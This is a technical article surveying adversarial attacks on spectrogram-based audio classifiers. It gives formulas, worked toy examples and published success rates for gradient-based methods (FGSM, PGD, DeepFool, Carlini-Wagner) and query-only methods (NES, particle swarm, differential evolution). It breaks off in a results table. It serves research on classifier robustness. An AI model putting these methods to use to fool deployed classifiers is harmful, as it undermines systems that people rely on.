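# Adversarial attacks on spectrogram-based audio classifiers, and how their perturbations differ from those on images

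## What does a spectrogram-based classifier take as input, and what is an adversarial attack on it?

An audio classifier is a program that takes a recording and returns a label, such as a music genre, an instrument, a spoken word, or a kind of street noise. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and most of those take a spectrogram as input. A spectrogram is an array that shows how strong each frequency is in each short slice of the recording. It can be drawn as a picture, with time on one axis and frequency on the other, and researchers have largely treated it as one, using network designs and sometimes trained weights from image recognition.

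Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made neural networks mislabel images by changing the images so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, adapted the method to networks that classify music by genre. Work on audio has faced an added complication ever since, because an altered spectrogram may not correspond to any sound, whereas a photograph with altered pixels is still a photograph.

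### From waveform to input array

For example, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, cut 30-second music tracks into overlapping five-second clips for their classifier. At 22,050 samples per second, each clip is a list of 110,250 numbers.

The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) turns this list into a table. It takes a slice of 512 samples (about 23 milliseconds), computes how much of each frequency the slice contains, moves along by 256 samples and repeats:

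F[m, u] = Σ w[l] · x[l + uH] · e^(−2πi·ml/L), summed over l from 0 to L − 1

Here x is the waveform, u numbers the slices, m numbers the frequencies, L is the slice length (512 samples), H is the step between slices (256 samples), and w is a window, a set of weights that usually fades each slice in and out. Five seconds of audio give 431 slices, each with values at 257 frequencies from 0 to 11,025 Hz, about 43 Hz apart. Other settings are possible. Kereliuk and colleagues used slices of 1,024 samples, which separate neighbouring frequencies twice as finely but blur events in time twice as much.

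Every entry in this table is a complex number, with a magnitude (how strong the frequency is) and a phase (where the wave is in its cycle). The classifier receives only the magnitudes. Discarding the phases is usually reasonable for recognition, because a delay of a fraction of a millisecond scrambles them but barely changes the magnitudes, and it doesn't change what the sound is. The clip becomes an array of 431 by 257 magnitudes, or 110,767 numbers, about as many as the waveform had. Without the phases, it is hard to turn an altered spectrogram back into sound.

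Many systems then pool the 257 frequencies into a smaller number of mel bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly matching human pitch perception. Koerich and colleagues used 64 bands, giving a mel array of 431 by 64, or 27,584 values. Under one common formula for the mel scale, 2595 · log10(1 + f/700), about 20 of the 64 bands cover the 24 STFT frequencies below 1,000 Hz, while about 14 cover the roughly 130 STFT frequencies in the upper half of the range.

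The next step is usually to take the logarithm, which gives a log-mel spectrogram. Fonseca, Plakal and colleagues (2018), in *General-purpose Tagging of Freesound Audio with AudioSet Labels*, first add a small offset to avoid numerical problems in near-silent bands. Because of the logarithm, adding a perturbation to the array multiplies the underlying magnitudes. Adding 0.1 to a natural-log value raises the magnitude by about 10.5 per cent, which is a large absolute change in a loud band and a tiny one in a quiet band.

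The last step before the network is normalisation, which varies considerably between papers. Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, attacked several models that divide the log-mel array by its largest absolute value. Kereliuk and colleagues, who fed plain magnitudes to their networks, subtracted the training-set mean from each input dimension and divided by the standard deviation. Gong, Chung and Glass (2021), in *AST*, scaled their log-mel values to give the whole dataset a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A perturbation of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of the largest absolute value in the models Subramanian and colleagues attacked, but a fifth of a standard deviation in *AST*, so the perturbation limits in different papers are often not directly comparable.

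### Why image networks fit such an array

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over its input and responds to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. This suits photographs, which are full of edges, and Kereliuk and colleagues point out that audio also has repeating structure, in harmonics and rhythms. Koerich and colleagues use a small CNN with four convolutional layers of 3-by-3 filters, a layer of 1,024 units, and an output for each of ten genres. In *PANNs*, Kong, Cao and colleagues (2019) modelled a larger network, CNN14, on the image network VGG. CNN14 recurs in the attack literature and takes an input of 1,000 time frames by 64 mel bands. Kong and colleagues also noted that earlier networks working directly on the waveform had not outperformed those with log-mel input, which partly explains why spectrogram input has remained in use.

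Gong and colleagues introduced the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST). Instead of using the usual sliding filters, a transformer cuts the input into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. AST cuts a 128-band log-mel spectrogram into overlapping patches of 16 by 16 values, 1,212 of them for a ten-second clip. It starts from the weights of a transformer trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They expected this to work because "images and audio spectrograms have similar formats". A photograph has three colour channels and a spectrogram has one, so they averaged the three sets of input weights. On the smaller training set of AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with 527 sound labels, the photographic weights raised mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1) from 0.148 to 0.347. On the full set of about two million clips, the gain was smaller, from 0.366 to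 0.459.

The resemblance between spectrograms and images is useful, but findings in the same papers suggest it is loose. Kereliuk and colleagues gave their first layer tall filters, 400 frequencies by 4 time frames, because the harmonics of a single sound can spread over much of the audible range, and a small square patch would miss that. Gong and colleagues found that tall thin patches in time order did slightly better than square ones when they trained from scratch (0.154 against 0.143), but they kept the square ones because no ImageNet weights existed for the other shape.

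Both CNNs and transformers remain in use. Erol, Senocak and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Mamba*, describe transformers as the preferred choice but propose replacing their computationally heavy attention step. *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (2026) compares CNNs with AST. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, attack both a CNN (CNN14) and a spectrogram transformer (PaSST).

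### What counts as an attack

An attacker adds a perturbation r to the input x of a classifier f. Szegedy and colleagues defined the attack as finding the smallest r for which f(x + r) equals a chosen wrong label, while every pixel of x + r stays within its legal range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stress that such perturbations are small but "intentionally worst-case". Random noise is far less effective. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read but still left accuracy at 51 per cent. Perturbations computed for the particular network reduced accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

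A targeted attack tries to make the classifier give one particular wrong label, such as "snare drum" for a cello clip. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do, so with 41 classes, 40 answers count as success. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on how the experimenter picks the target. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports results for random, easiest and hardest targets. It also notes that if a classifier is right only 80 per cent of the time, the easiest attack needs no change in 20 per cent of cases. Music-genre networks often have error rates of about that size, so an attack's success rate means little unless we know whether it includes clips that the network already got wrong.

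The other main distinction is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each input value slightly to increase the classifier's error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed only that they could submit inputs and see the labels. They used the labels to train a substitute network, attacked the substitute with white-box methods, and submitted the results to the original, an image classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. It misclassified 84.24 per cent of them. An adversarial example that works on a model it was not made for is said to transfer. Subramanian and colleagues use a finer scale for audio, with a middle level in which the attacker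 knows the architecture and the outputs but not the weights.

Unlike image attackers, attackers of audio classifiers must also choose where in the pipeline to make the change. The simplest option is to treat the spectrogram as the input and perturb its values directly, as Koerich and colleagues did. An end-to-end attack instead changes the waveform, using gradients computed back through the spectrogram calculation. Perturbing the spectrogram directly requires access to the system between the Fourier transform and the network. Very few real attackers have that access, and those who can only upload a file or play a sound need to produce a waveform.

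### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Carlini and Wagner describe three measures that most attacks use. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the value-by-value differences between the altered input and the original.

- L0 is the number of values that changed.
- L2 is √(v₁² + v₂² + …), the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, max |vᵢ|.

L0, L2 and L-infinity can give very different sizes for the same change. Adding 0.01 to each of the 27,584 values in the mel array above gives an L-infinity of 0.01, an L0 of 27,584 and an L2 of about 1.66. Adding the whole 1.66 to a single value instead gives the same L2, but L0 falls to 1 and L-infinity rises to 1.66. An attacker working under a limit, usually written epsilon, will therefore produce small changes across the whole array or large changes to a few values, depending on which measure is limited. Carlini and Wagner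 conceded that none of the three is a perfect measure of what people perceive, even for images, where changing a value at least changes brightness.

For sound, the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. It compares root-mean-square levels, where the level of a waveform x with N samples is RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_N²)/N):

SNR = 20 · log10( RMS(x) / RMS(v) )

A higher figure means a quieter perturbation. At 20 dB the logarithm equals 1, so the perturbation has one tenth of the recording's amplitude; at 40 dB the logarithm equals 2, and it has one hundredth. Halving the perturbation adds about 6 dB. (Koerich and colleagues call the quantity inside the logarithm "power", but their formula for it is the root-mean-square level, which is why the factor is 20. With true power it would be 10.)

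SNR depends only on the perturbation's L2 norm relative to the recording's, since the number of samples cancels out of the ratio. It also averages over the whole clip, so a perturbation confined to one second of a five-second clip can have more than twice the amplitude of one spread evenly, with the same SNR. This is one reason SNR is a poor guide to whether anyone can hear the change.

### The recordings

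Six datasets recur in this literature:

- GTZAN has 1,000 music clips of 30 seconds, 100 for each of ten genres.
- ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second environmental sounds in 50 classes, from animals to household noises.
- UrbanSound8K has 8,732 clips of up to four seconds in ten classes of city sound, such as sirens and jackhammers. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019), in *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, use it alongside ESC-50.
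- FSDKaggle2018, which Fonseca and colleagues assembled from the sound-sharing site Freesound, has 11,073 clips in 41 categories, between 0.3 and 30 seconds long.
- NSynth has four-second single notes from 1,006 instruments. Engel, Resnick and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Audio Synthesis of Musical Notes with WaveNet Autoencoders*, count 306,043 notes, and Dettmer and colleagues count 305,979.
- SpeechCommands has 105,829 recordings of 35 single words, each a second long or less, from 2,618 speakers. Warden (2018), in *Speech Commands*, collected them through ordinary phone and laptop microphones.

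*The GTZAN dataset* (Sturm, 2013) catalogues repeated tracks, wrong labels and distorted files in GTZAN. When Kereliuk and colleagues removed the faulty files and kept each artist within a single partition, the share of clips their systems recognised fell by more than 30 percentage points in most classes. Koerich and colleagues reply that the faults do not affect their work because they measure vulnerability, not accuracy. Comparing the same network on the same clips before and after an attack is valid. But a network that scores well partly because its training data included the same artists may have learned little about genre. If so, its collapse under attack is weak evidence about networks that have learned to recognise genre.

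## How do image attacks work on a spectrogram?

An attack designed for images works on a list of numbers, which don't have to be pixels. The same code can run on a spectrogram once the attacker sets how large a change to allow and which values are legal. Most of these attacks use the gradient of a loss J(x, y), which measures how far the classifier's output for input x is from label y. They compute this gradient with respect to each cell of the spectrogram and use it to adjust the input, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights.

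A toy case makes the attacks easier to compare. Take a spectrogram with only four cells, x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4), and a classifier that computes the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 3x₄ + 0.3

and answers "siren" if the score is positive and "jackhammer" if it is negative. Here the score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the answer is "siren". The weights are w = (2, −1, 1, −3), and an attacker has to lower the score by slightly more than 0.2.

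### FGSM: one equal step in every cell

The fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct label, and the sign function turns every positive number into +1 and every negative one into −1. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by replacing the loss with a straight-line approximation around x. The formula gives the perturbation that raises this approximation most while no cell changes by more than ε. FGSM therefore doesn't look for a small perturbation. The attacker fixes its L-infinity size in advance, and practically every cell changes by the full amount.

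In the toy case, FGSM lowers cells 1 and 3 and raises cells 2 and 4. Each change lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of the cell's weight, for a total of 7ε, so the label flips once ε exceeds 0.2/7, or about 0.0286. With ε = 0.03, the array becomes (0.57, 0.23, 0.07, 0.43) and the score is −0.01. For a linear classifier, no perturbation within the same L-infinity limit lowers the score more.

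The same arithmetic explains why tiny steps are enough on a real input. With n cells and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by ε·m·n, so adding cells increases the effect without increasing the L-infinity size, which stays at ε. A 27,584-cell mel array has far more cells than the toy example, although its individual weights will usually be much smaller. Random noise of the same size moves the score much less, because its signs match those of the weights only by chance and the contributions mostly cancel.

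For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either version requires a single backward pass through the network.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used software package, prints the formula without the sign function. This can mislead readers because it describes a different attack, in which the changes in the toy case would be in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1 : 3 instead of equal. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists that variant separately, as the fast gradient value method. The difference is considerable on a spectrogram, because with the sign function a cell that barely affects the network's output changes as much as the cell that affects it most.

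### Which values are legal?

Pixel values in an 8-bit image must fall between 0 and 255. Attack code usually clips the altered image to this range, though clipping is optional in the CleverHans library. The range of a spectrogram's values depends on how it was preprocessed.

A single pair of clipping bounds copied from image code is wrong for spectrograms, because the range of valid values depends on the representation. Magnitudes cannot fall below zero, but they have no fixed ceiling. In the toy case, an ε of 0.12 would take the third cell from 0.1 to −0.02, and clipping would bring it back to 0, so the cell would change by 0.1 instead of 0.12. Log-mel values can be negative, and their floor is the logarithm of the offset the system adds before taking logarithms. Kereliuk and colleagues subtracted a mean μᵢ from the magnitudes and divided by a standard deviation σᵢ for each input dimension,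 which moves the floor to −μᵢ/σᵢ, a value that differs from one dimension to the next.

Dividing an array by its largest absolute value causes a subtler problem. Every value then lies between −1 and 1, and at least one is exactly −1 or 1. FGSM moves that cell along with the others. If it moves towards zero and no other cell is at −1 or 1, the preprocessing could not have produced the resulting array from any recording, even though every value is within bounds.

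The attacker also has to choose a new ε for spectrograms. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on handwritten digits because the pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and people can still read the digits after a change of that size. For a photograph they used 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit encoding. Neither reason applies to log-mel values. If the normalisation divides natural-log magnitudes by a number d, a limit of ε on the normalised array allows the magnitudes to change by a factor of up to e^(ε·d). With d = 10, an ε of 0.03 lets the magnitude in every band rise by up to 35 per cent.

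### BIM and PGD: many small steps

A neural network is only roughly linear, and the gradient at x may point the wrong way by the time the input has moved a distance of ε. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore split the step. Their basic iterative method starts at the original input and repeats

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)) )

where α is a small step, and the clipping keeps each value within ε of the original and inside the legal range. Like FGSM it raises the loss within an L-infinity limit, but it recomputes the gradient after every step. On photographs, they found that FGSM with a large ε buried the picture under noise, while the iterative version produced much finer changes and fooled the network more often.

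Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step on the scale from 0 to 255, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, where ε is the limit on a pixel's total change. That gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, a few more than a pixel needs to reach its limit. On another scale, 1.25ε becomes roughly 1.25 · ε/α, where α is the step size, and α has to shrink along with ε.

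In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020) give a step size of 1 for spectrograms and perturbation limits from 0.0015 upwards. On a spectrogram scaled from 0 to 1, that step would change every cell by hundreds of times the smallest limit. Clipping would then reduce the change to the limit, making the first iteration the same as plain FGSM. They call the step size adjustable, so their experiments may well have used a different value.

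Sallo and colleagues run the method in two ways. BIM-a stops at the first input that the network misclassifies, while BIM-b runs for a preset number of steps. BIM-b usually gives a more confident wrong answer but a larger perturbation. They also limit the perturbation's L2 norm instead of its L-infinity norm. Clipping cell by cell cannot enforce an L2 limit, so the usual method is to shrink the whole perturbation r to ε · r/‖r‖₂ whenever its L2 norm exceeds ε.

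Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure in a more general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)) )

where Π returns the nearest point in the set of allowed inputs. With an L-infinity limit, Π is just clipping. The practical difference from BIM is that they started from random points inside the limit and repeated the attack many times. From 100,000 random starts on each of five images, the attack reached many different perturbations, but their losses were very similar. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs, so for spectrograms it remains a conjecture about untested inputs. On the toy classifier, restarts make no difference,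 because every run ends at the FGSM solution.

Π is useful for audio because it can project onto any set, including one with more structure than a box. Kereliuk and colleagues used such a projection to keep their altered arrays close to spectrograms of real sounds, and Dettmer and colleagues used PGD to search over filters instead of cells.

### JSMA: a few cells, changed a lot

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wanted to change as few pixels as possible, so the size measure is L0. Their Jacobian-based saliency map attack is always targeted. It computes how strongly each cell i affects each of the network's outputs Fⱼ, and then scores the cells for a target label t:

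S[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · | Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ |, summed over all labels j other than t

The score is zero if raising the cell would lower the target output or raise the sum of the other outputs. The attack raises the highest-scoring cells by a fixed amount θ, recomputes the map, and repeats until the label changes or the number of altered cells reaches a limit. A second map, with the signs reversed, finds cells to lower. Sallo and colleagues print only a formula of this second form for their spectrograms. Raising a cell adds sound at one time and frequency and lowering it removes sound, so the choice of map matters more than it would for a greyscale pixel.

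In the toy case, let the "jackhammer" output be −s and the "siren" output s. The map for raising cells gives scores of 0, 1, 0 and 9, and the map for lowering them gives 4, 0, 1 and 0. The fourth cell has the highest score, and raising it by just over 0.2/3, or 0.067, flips the label. This is more than twice the FGSM step, but the other three cells stay the same.

The real attack fixes θ in advance instead of computing this minimum. Papernot and colleagues set θ to 1 for digits, which turns a blank pixel fully on in one step. They also dropped a pixel from the search once it reached 0 or 1. Magnitudes in a spectrogram have no fixed maximum, so without an artificial ceiling the attack could keep raising the same cell indefinitely. The attacker has to choose both the ceiling and the step size. Sallo and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 iterations and a scaling factor from 0 to 250.

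In practice, Papernot and colleagues search for pairs of pixels, because very few single pixels pass both tests. In their example, one pixel raises the target output by 5 but also raises the others by 0.1, and a second lowers the target by 0.5 but lowers the others by 6. Only the pair together passes both tests. A 28-by-28 image has 306,936 pairs, while the 27,584-value mel array has about 380 million, so searching them all at every step becomes very slow.

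The choice of which outputs to differentiate also matters. If they are probabilities that add up to 1, any gain for the target equals the total loss of the other classes, so the second factor in S[i] repeats the first. Carlini and Wagner report that the attack normally uses the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities in its last step. With logits, the two factors carry different information.

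### DeepFool: the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out to measure how close an input lies to a wrong label, and therefore minimised the L2 distance. For a linear classifier there is an exact answer. The boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest way to it is straight along the weights:

r = −( s(x) / ‖w‖₂² ) · w

In the toy case ‖w‖₂² is 4 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 15, so r = (−0.0267, +0.0133, −0.0133, +0.04). Its length is 0.0516, compared with 0.0571 for FGSM. This perturbation moves the input exactly to the boundary, where the score is zero, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. Here, the score becomes −0.004.

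A network's boundaries are curved, and it usually has more than two labels. DeepFool therefore repeats the calculation. At each step it takes every label k other than the original label c, computes the gap fₖ(x) − f_c(x) between the two outputs and the gradient dₖ of that gap, and estimates the distance to the boundary as

|fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖dₖ‖₂

DeepFool moves the input to the nearest estimated decision boundary, recomputes the estimates, and repeats until the label changes. The attack is untargeted because the wrong label depends on which boundary is nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that the procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

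DeepFool's advantage over FGSM depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread across the cells. For a linear classifier with n cells, the FGSM perturbation is longer than DeepFool's by a factor of √n · ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁, which is only 1.11 in the toy case. If the weight were split equally among 1 per cent of the cells and the rest had none, the factor would be 10. On two ImageNet networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured FGSM perturbations 13 and 25 times as long as DeepFool's. Part of this gap arises because they used one ε for FGSM across the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images, while DeepFool sized its perturbation separately for each image.

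DeepFool as published does not clip its output, so an attacker who uses it on magnitudes has to set negative values to zero and then check that the label is still wrong. Each step needs a gradient for every label, so the computation grows with the number of classes, from 10 gradients per step for GTZAN to 50 for ESC-50. Because distances in a log-mel array measure relative changes, a DeepFool perturbation that is minimal there is generally not the one with the highest SNR in the waveform.

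If DeepFool uses the L-infinity norm to measure perturbation size instead, it changes every cell by |s(x)|/‖w‖₁, with signs that lower the score. In the toy case, that change is 0.0286, the same as in the FGSM solution, so the two attacks differ there only in how they measure size.

### L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner: searching for the smallest perturbation

The oldest of these methods is also one of the slowest. Szegedy and colleagues could not solve their smallest-perturbation problem directly, so for a chosen label l they minimised a weighted sum:

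c · |r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The first term keeps the perturbation small and the second pushes the input towards label l. L-BFGS, a general optimisation method that estimates curvature from recent gradients, finds the best r for a given c, and an outer search adjusts c. Szegedy and colleagues describe looking for the minimum c that works, but c multiplies the perturbation's size in the formula, so the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still yields label l. Their version of L-BFGS accepts bounds on the variables, which suits a spectrogram whose floor differs from cell to cell.

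Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum and reconsidered each part of it. In their L2 attack, they minimise

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max{ Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t } − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Here Zᵢ are the logits and t is the target label. The inner difference is how far the highest logit among the other labels exceeds the target's. Once the target leads by κ, f stops falling and only the size term affects the optimization. With κ = 0 the attack stops at the decision boundary, and a larger κ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label.

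The toy case shows the effect of c when κ = 0 and the score s is the lead of "siren" over "jackhammer". As long as the score is positive, the sum is smallest at r = −(c/2) · w, where the score is 0.2 − 7.5c. With c = 0.01, the search stops at a score of 0.125 and the attack fails. At c = 0.0267, the score reaches zero. Any larger c gives the same r, which is the perturbation DeepFool finds.

On a real network, a large c makes the search less effective, because its first steps move quickly towards the wrong label regardless of how much they change the input. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. They use 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, or 200,000 steps per image. They report that 1,000 steps per round were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the best result. On spectrograms, Sallo and colleagues used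 one to seven rounds, with 25 to 1,500 steps each.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, and the worst produced perturbations three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Its gradient is tiny near the original input and large near the boundary, so no single c balances the two terms along the whole path. Carlini and Wagner recommend computing f from the logits, but some audio networks don't have a single set of logits. Two of the models that Subramanian and colleagues attacked average the probabilities from eight separate output layers, so the attack had to use the averaged probabilities. It still succeeded on almost every clip.

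To keep pixels between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner replaced each pixel with a new variable z and set x′ = ½(tanh(z) + 1). The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so x′ is always legal and no clipping is necessary. For a spectrogram with floor a and ceiling b, the corresponding formulas are

x′ = a + ½(b − a)(tanh(z) + 1), starting from z = artanh( 2(x − a)/(b − a) − 1 )

Sallo and colleagues print this starting point with arctan, the inverse tangent, where it needs artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and they omit the rescaling to the range from −1 to 1. For the first toy cell, 0.6, the correct formula gives z = 0.203, which converts back to 0.6. The printed formula gives z = 0.540, which converts back to 0.747, so the search would begin with a change several times larger than the whole attack needs. *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*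 mistakenly reverses the inequality that defines success, so minimising the sum as printed would push the input away from the target label.

A silent spectrogram cell exactly at the floor corresponds to z = −∞, where tanh is flat and the gradient vanishes, so the search can hardly change it. Carlini and Wagner widened the range slightly to avoid dividing by zero, but cells near the floor still change slowly. In a waveform, silence is at 0, the middle of the range from −1 to 1, where values change most easily. The same attack can therefore alter a pause in a recording more easily when it changes the waveform than when it changes the spectrogram.

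Images must be rounded to whole pixel values, which can undo a very small perturbation. A spectrogram stored as floating-point numbers doesn't need this rounding, but one saved as an 8-bit picture does.

On the toy classifier, each type of attack is the best by the measure it was built for:

| Attack | Change in the four cells | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, PGD | −0.0286, +0.0286, −0.0286, +0.0286 | 4 | 0.0571 | 0.0286 |
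| DeepFool, L-BFGS, Carlini-Wagner | −0.0267, +0.0133, −0.0133, +0.0400 | 4 | 0.0516 | 0.0400 |
| JSMA, with an ideal step | 0, 0, 0, +0.0667 | 1 | 0.0667 | 0.0667 |

### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker who can only submit recordings and read off the scores can still estimate the gradient. Natural evolution strategies (NES) do this by trying random changes in pairs. For n random directions uₖ and a small distance σ, the estimate is

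g = (1/(2nσ)) · Σ [ L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ) ] · uₖ

where L is the score that the attacker wants to change. Each pair of queries measures how fast the score changes along one direction, and averaging over many directions gives an approximate gradient, which the attacker then uses in BIM or PGD.

In the toy case, the direction (1, −1, 1, −1) gives a slope of 7 and hence the estimate (7, −7, 7, −7). The sizes are wrong but all four signs are right, which is enough for an attack that uses only signs. The direction (1, 1, 1, 1) gives the estimate (−1, −1, −1, −1), which has two wrong signs. Averaging these two estimates with those from (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) recovers the weights exactly and takes eight queries in total. For the same precision, a mel array of 27,584 cells would need 55,168 queries at every step of the attack. NES uses far fewer queries, but its estimate is noisy.

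Sallo and colleagues used an attack of this type on spectrograms, with an L-infinity limit of 0.001 or more, 500 iterations, and a search for the best distance σ. They warn that it needs a very large number of queries. The right σ depends on the scale of the array. If σ is too small, the scores barely differ and any rounding erases the difference. If it is too large, the slope no longer describes the classifier near x.

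Particle swarm optimisation does without gradients altogether. The attacker starts with a set of random perturbations, the particles, and scores each by submitting the altered recording. Every particle has a velocity, and in each round it moves according to

vᵢ ← a·vᵢ + b₁·r₁·(pᵢ − zᵢ) + b₂·r₂·(g − zᵢ), then zᵢ ← zᵢ + vᵢ

Here zᵢ is the current perturbation of particle i, pᵢ is the best that particle has found, and g is the best any particle has found. The numbers r₁ and r₂ are random, and a, b₁ and b₂ are settings. Each particle keeps some of its old motion and moves towards pᵢ and g. Subramanian and colleagues mention an early audio version, SirenAttack, which Du and colleagues tested on speech recognition, sound events and music genres.

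Differential evolution also keeps a population of perturbations, but makes new ones by recombining existing ones. It adds a fraction of the difference between two members to a third, then mixes some of the resulting values into an existing member. The result replaces that member only if it scores better. Suppose the toy population contains (0, 0, 0, 0.03), (0, 0.01, 0, 0.02) and (0.02, 0, 0, 0). Adding half the difference between the second and third to the first gives (−0.01, 0.005, 0, 0.04). Its toy score is 0.055, lower than the first perturbation's 0.11, so it replaces the first.

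Alexandropoulos (2025), in *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection*, ran both searches against several sound-event models, including the spectrogram transformer PaSST. Particle swarm optimisation produced the most effective attacks. Neither search limits the size of the perturbation by itself. Alexandropoulos added penalty terms for noise and tested at fixed SNRs. To fix the SNR, the attacker can multiply each perturbation v by RMS(x) / (RMS(v) · 10^(SNR/20)) before submitting it.

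*A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* attributes the appeal of such searches to the length of a waveform, which it says makes gradient-based optimisation require too much computation. This argument is weak because, without mel pooling, a spectrogram is about as long as the waveform, and a backward pass takes about the same computation however the attacker arranges the numbers. Length is a bigger problem for black-box searches, which have to explore all those dimensions by trial and error. The paper objects more convincingly that heuristic searches can aim for a wrong label but have no built-in way to keep the sound similar, so their output may resemble ordinary noise. Penalties like those of Alexandropoulos only partly address this, because they make the noise quieter without giving it any structure.

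The table below lists the earliest use found of each attack against a classifier with spectrogram input, regardless of whether the attacker changed the spectrogram or the waveform. For two of the attacks, the earliest use found is by Kereliuk and colleagues. Subramanian and colleagues describe that work as perturbing log-mel spectrograms, but the networks took plain magnitudes as input. The amount of computation listed is for one recording. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed FGSM at 20 milliseconds, DeepFool at 110 milliseconds and L-BFGS at over 4 seconds on a small digit-recognition network, using a 2015 laptop.

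| Attack | Size measure | Cost | Earliest use found |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | L2 | a full optimisation for each value of c | Kereliuk and colleagues (2015), modified |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 1 gradient | Kereliuk and colleagues (2015), modified |
| BIM | L-infinity, or L2 with a different projection | 1 gradient per step, often 10 to 20 steps | *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) |
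| PGD | any limit with a workable projection | as BIM, times the number of restarts | Dettmer and colleagues (2026), on filters |
| DeepFool | L2, or L-infinity | 1 gradient per class per step | Subramanian and colleagues (2019) |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2, with L0 and L-infinity versions | up to 200,000 gradient steps in the original | Subramanian and colleagues (2019) |
| JSMA | L0 | derivatives of the outputs and a search over pairs, at every step | Sallo and colleagues (2020) |
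| NES | L-infinity | 2 queries per random direction, at every step | Sallo and colleagues (2020) |
| Particle swarm optimisation | none built in; SNR in practice | 1 query per particle per round | Alexandropoulos (2025); SirenAttack earlier on sound events and genres |
| Differential evolution | none built in; SNR in practice | 1 query per new candidate | Alexandropoulos (2025) |

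## How often do the attacks succeed?

In 2019 Subramanian and colleagues ran four untargeted attacks on the same recordings and the same five networks, which came from a 2018 competition on the FSDKaggle2018 clips. VGG13 is a plain CNN. CRNN adds a recurrent layer, which processes the clip in time order, and GCNN adds gates that control how much of a signal passes from layer to layer. The other two are versions of DenseNet, whose blocks pass on their input along with their output. One takes a log-mel spectrogram and the other takes the waveform. Each network classifies between 81 and 90 per cent of unaltered test clips correctly.

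Attacking the whole dataset would have taken too long, so they picked six clips from each of the 41 categories. That gives 246 clips, or 1,230 attempts per attack across the five networks. White noise at an SNR of 20 dB changed the label in 21 per cent of attempts, and FGSM at the same SNR did so in 31 per cent. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack hardly ever failed:

| Network | Input | DeepFool success | DeepFool SNR | Carlini-Wagner success | Carlini-Wagner SNR |
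|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | log-mel | 100% | 52.5 dB | 100% | 52.1 dB |
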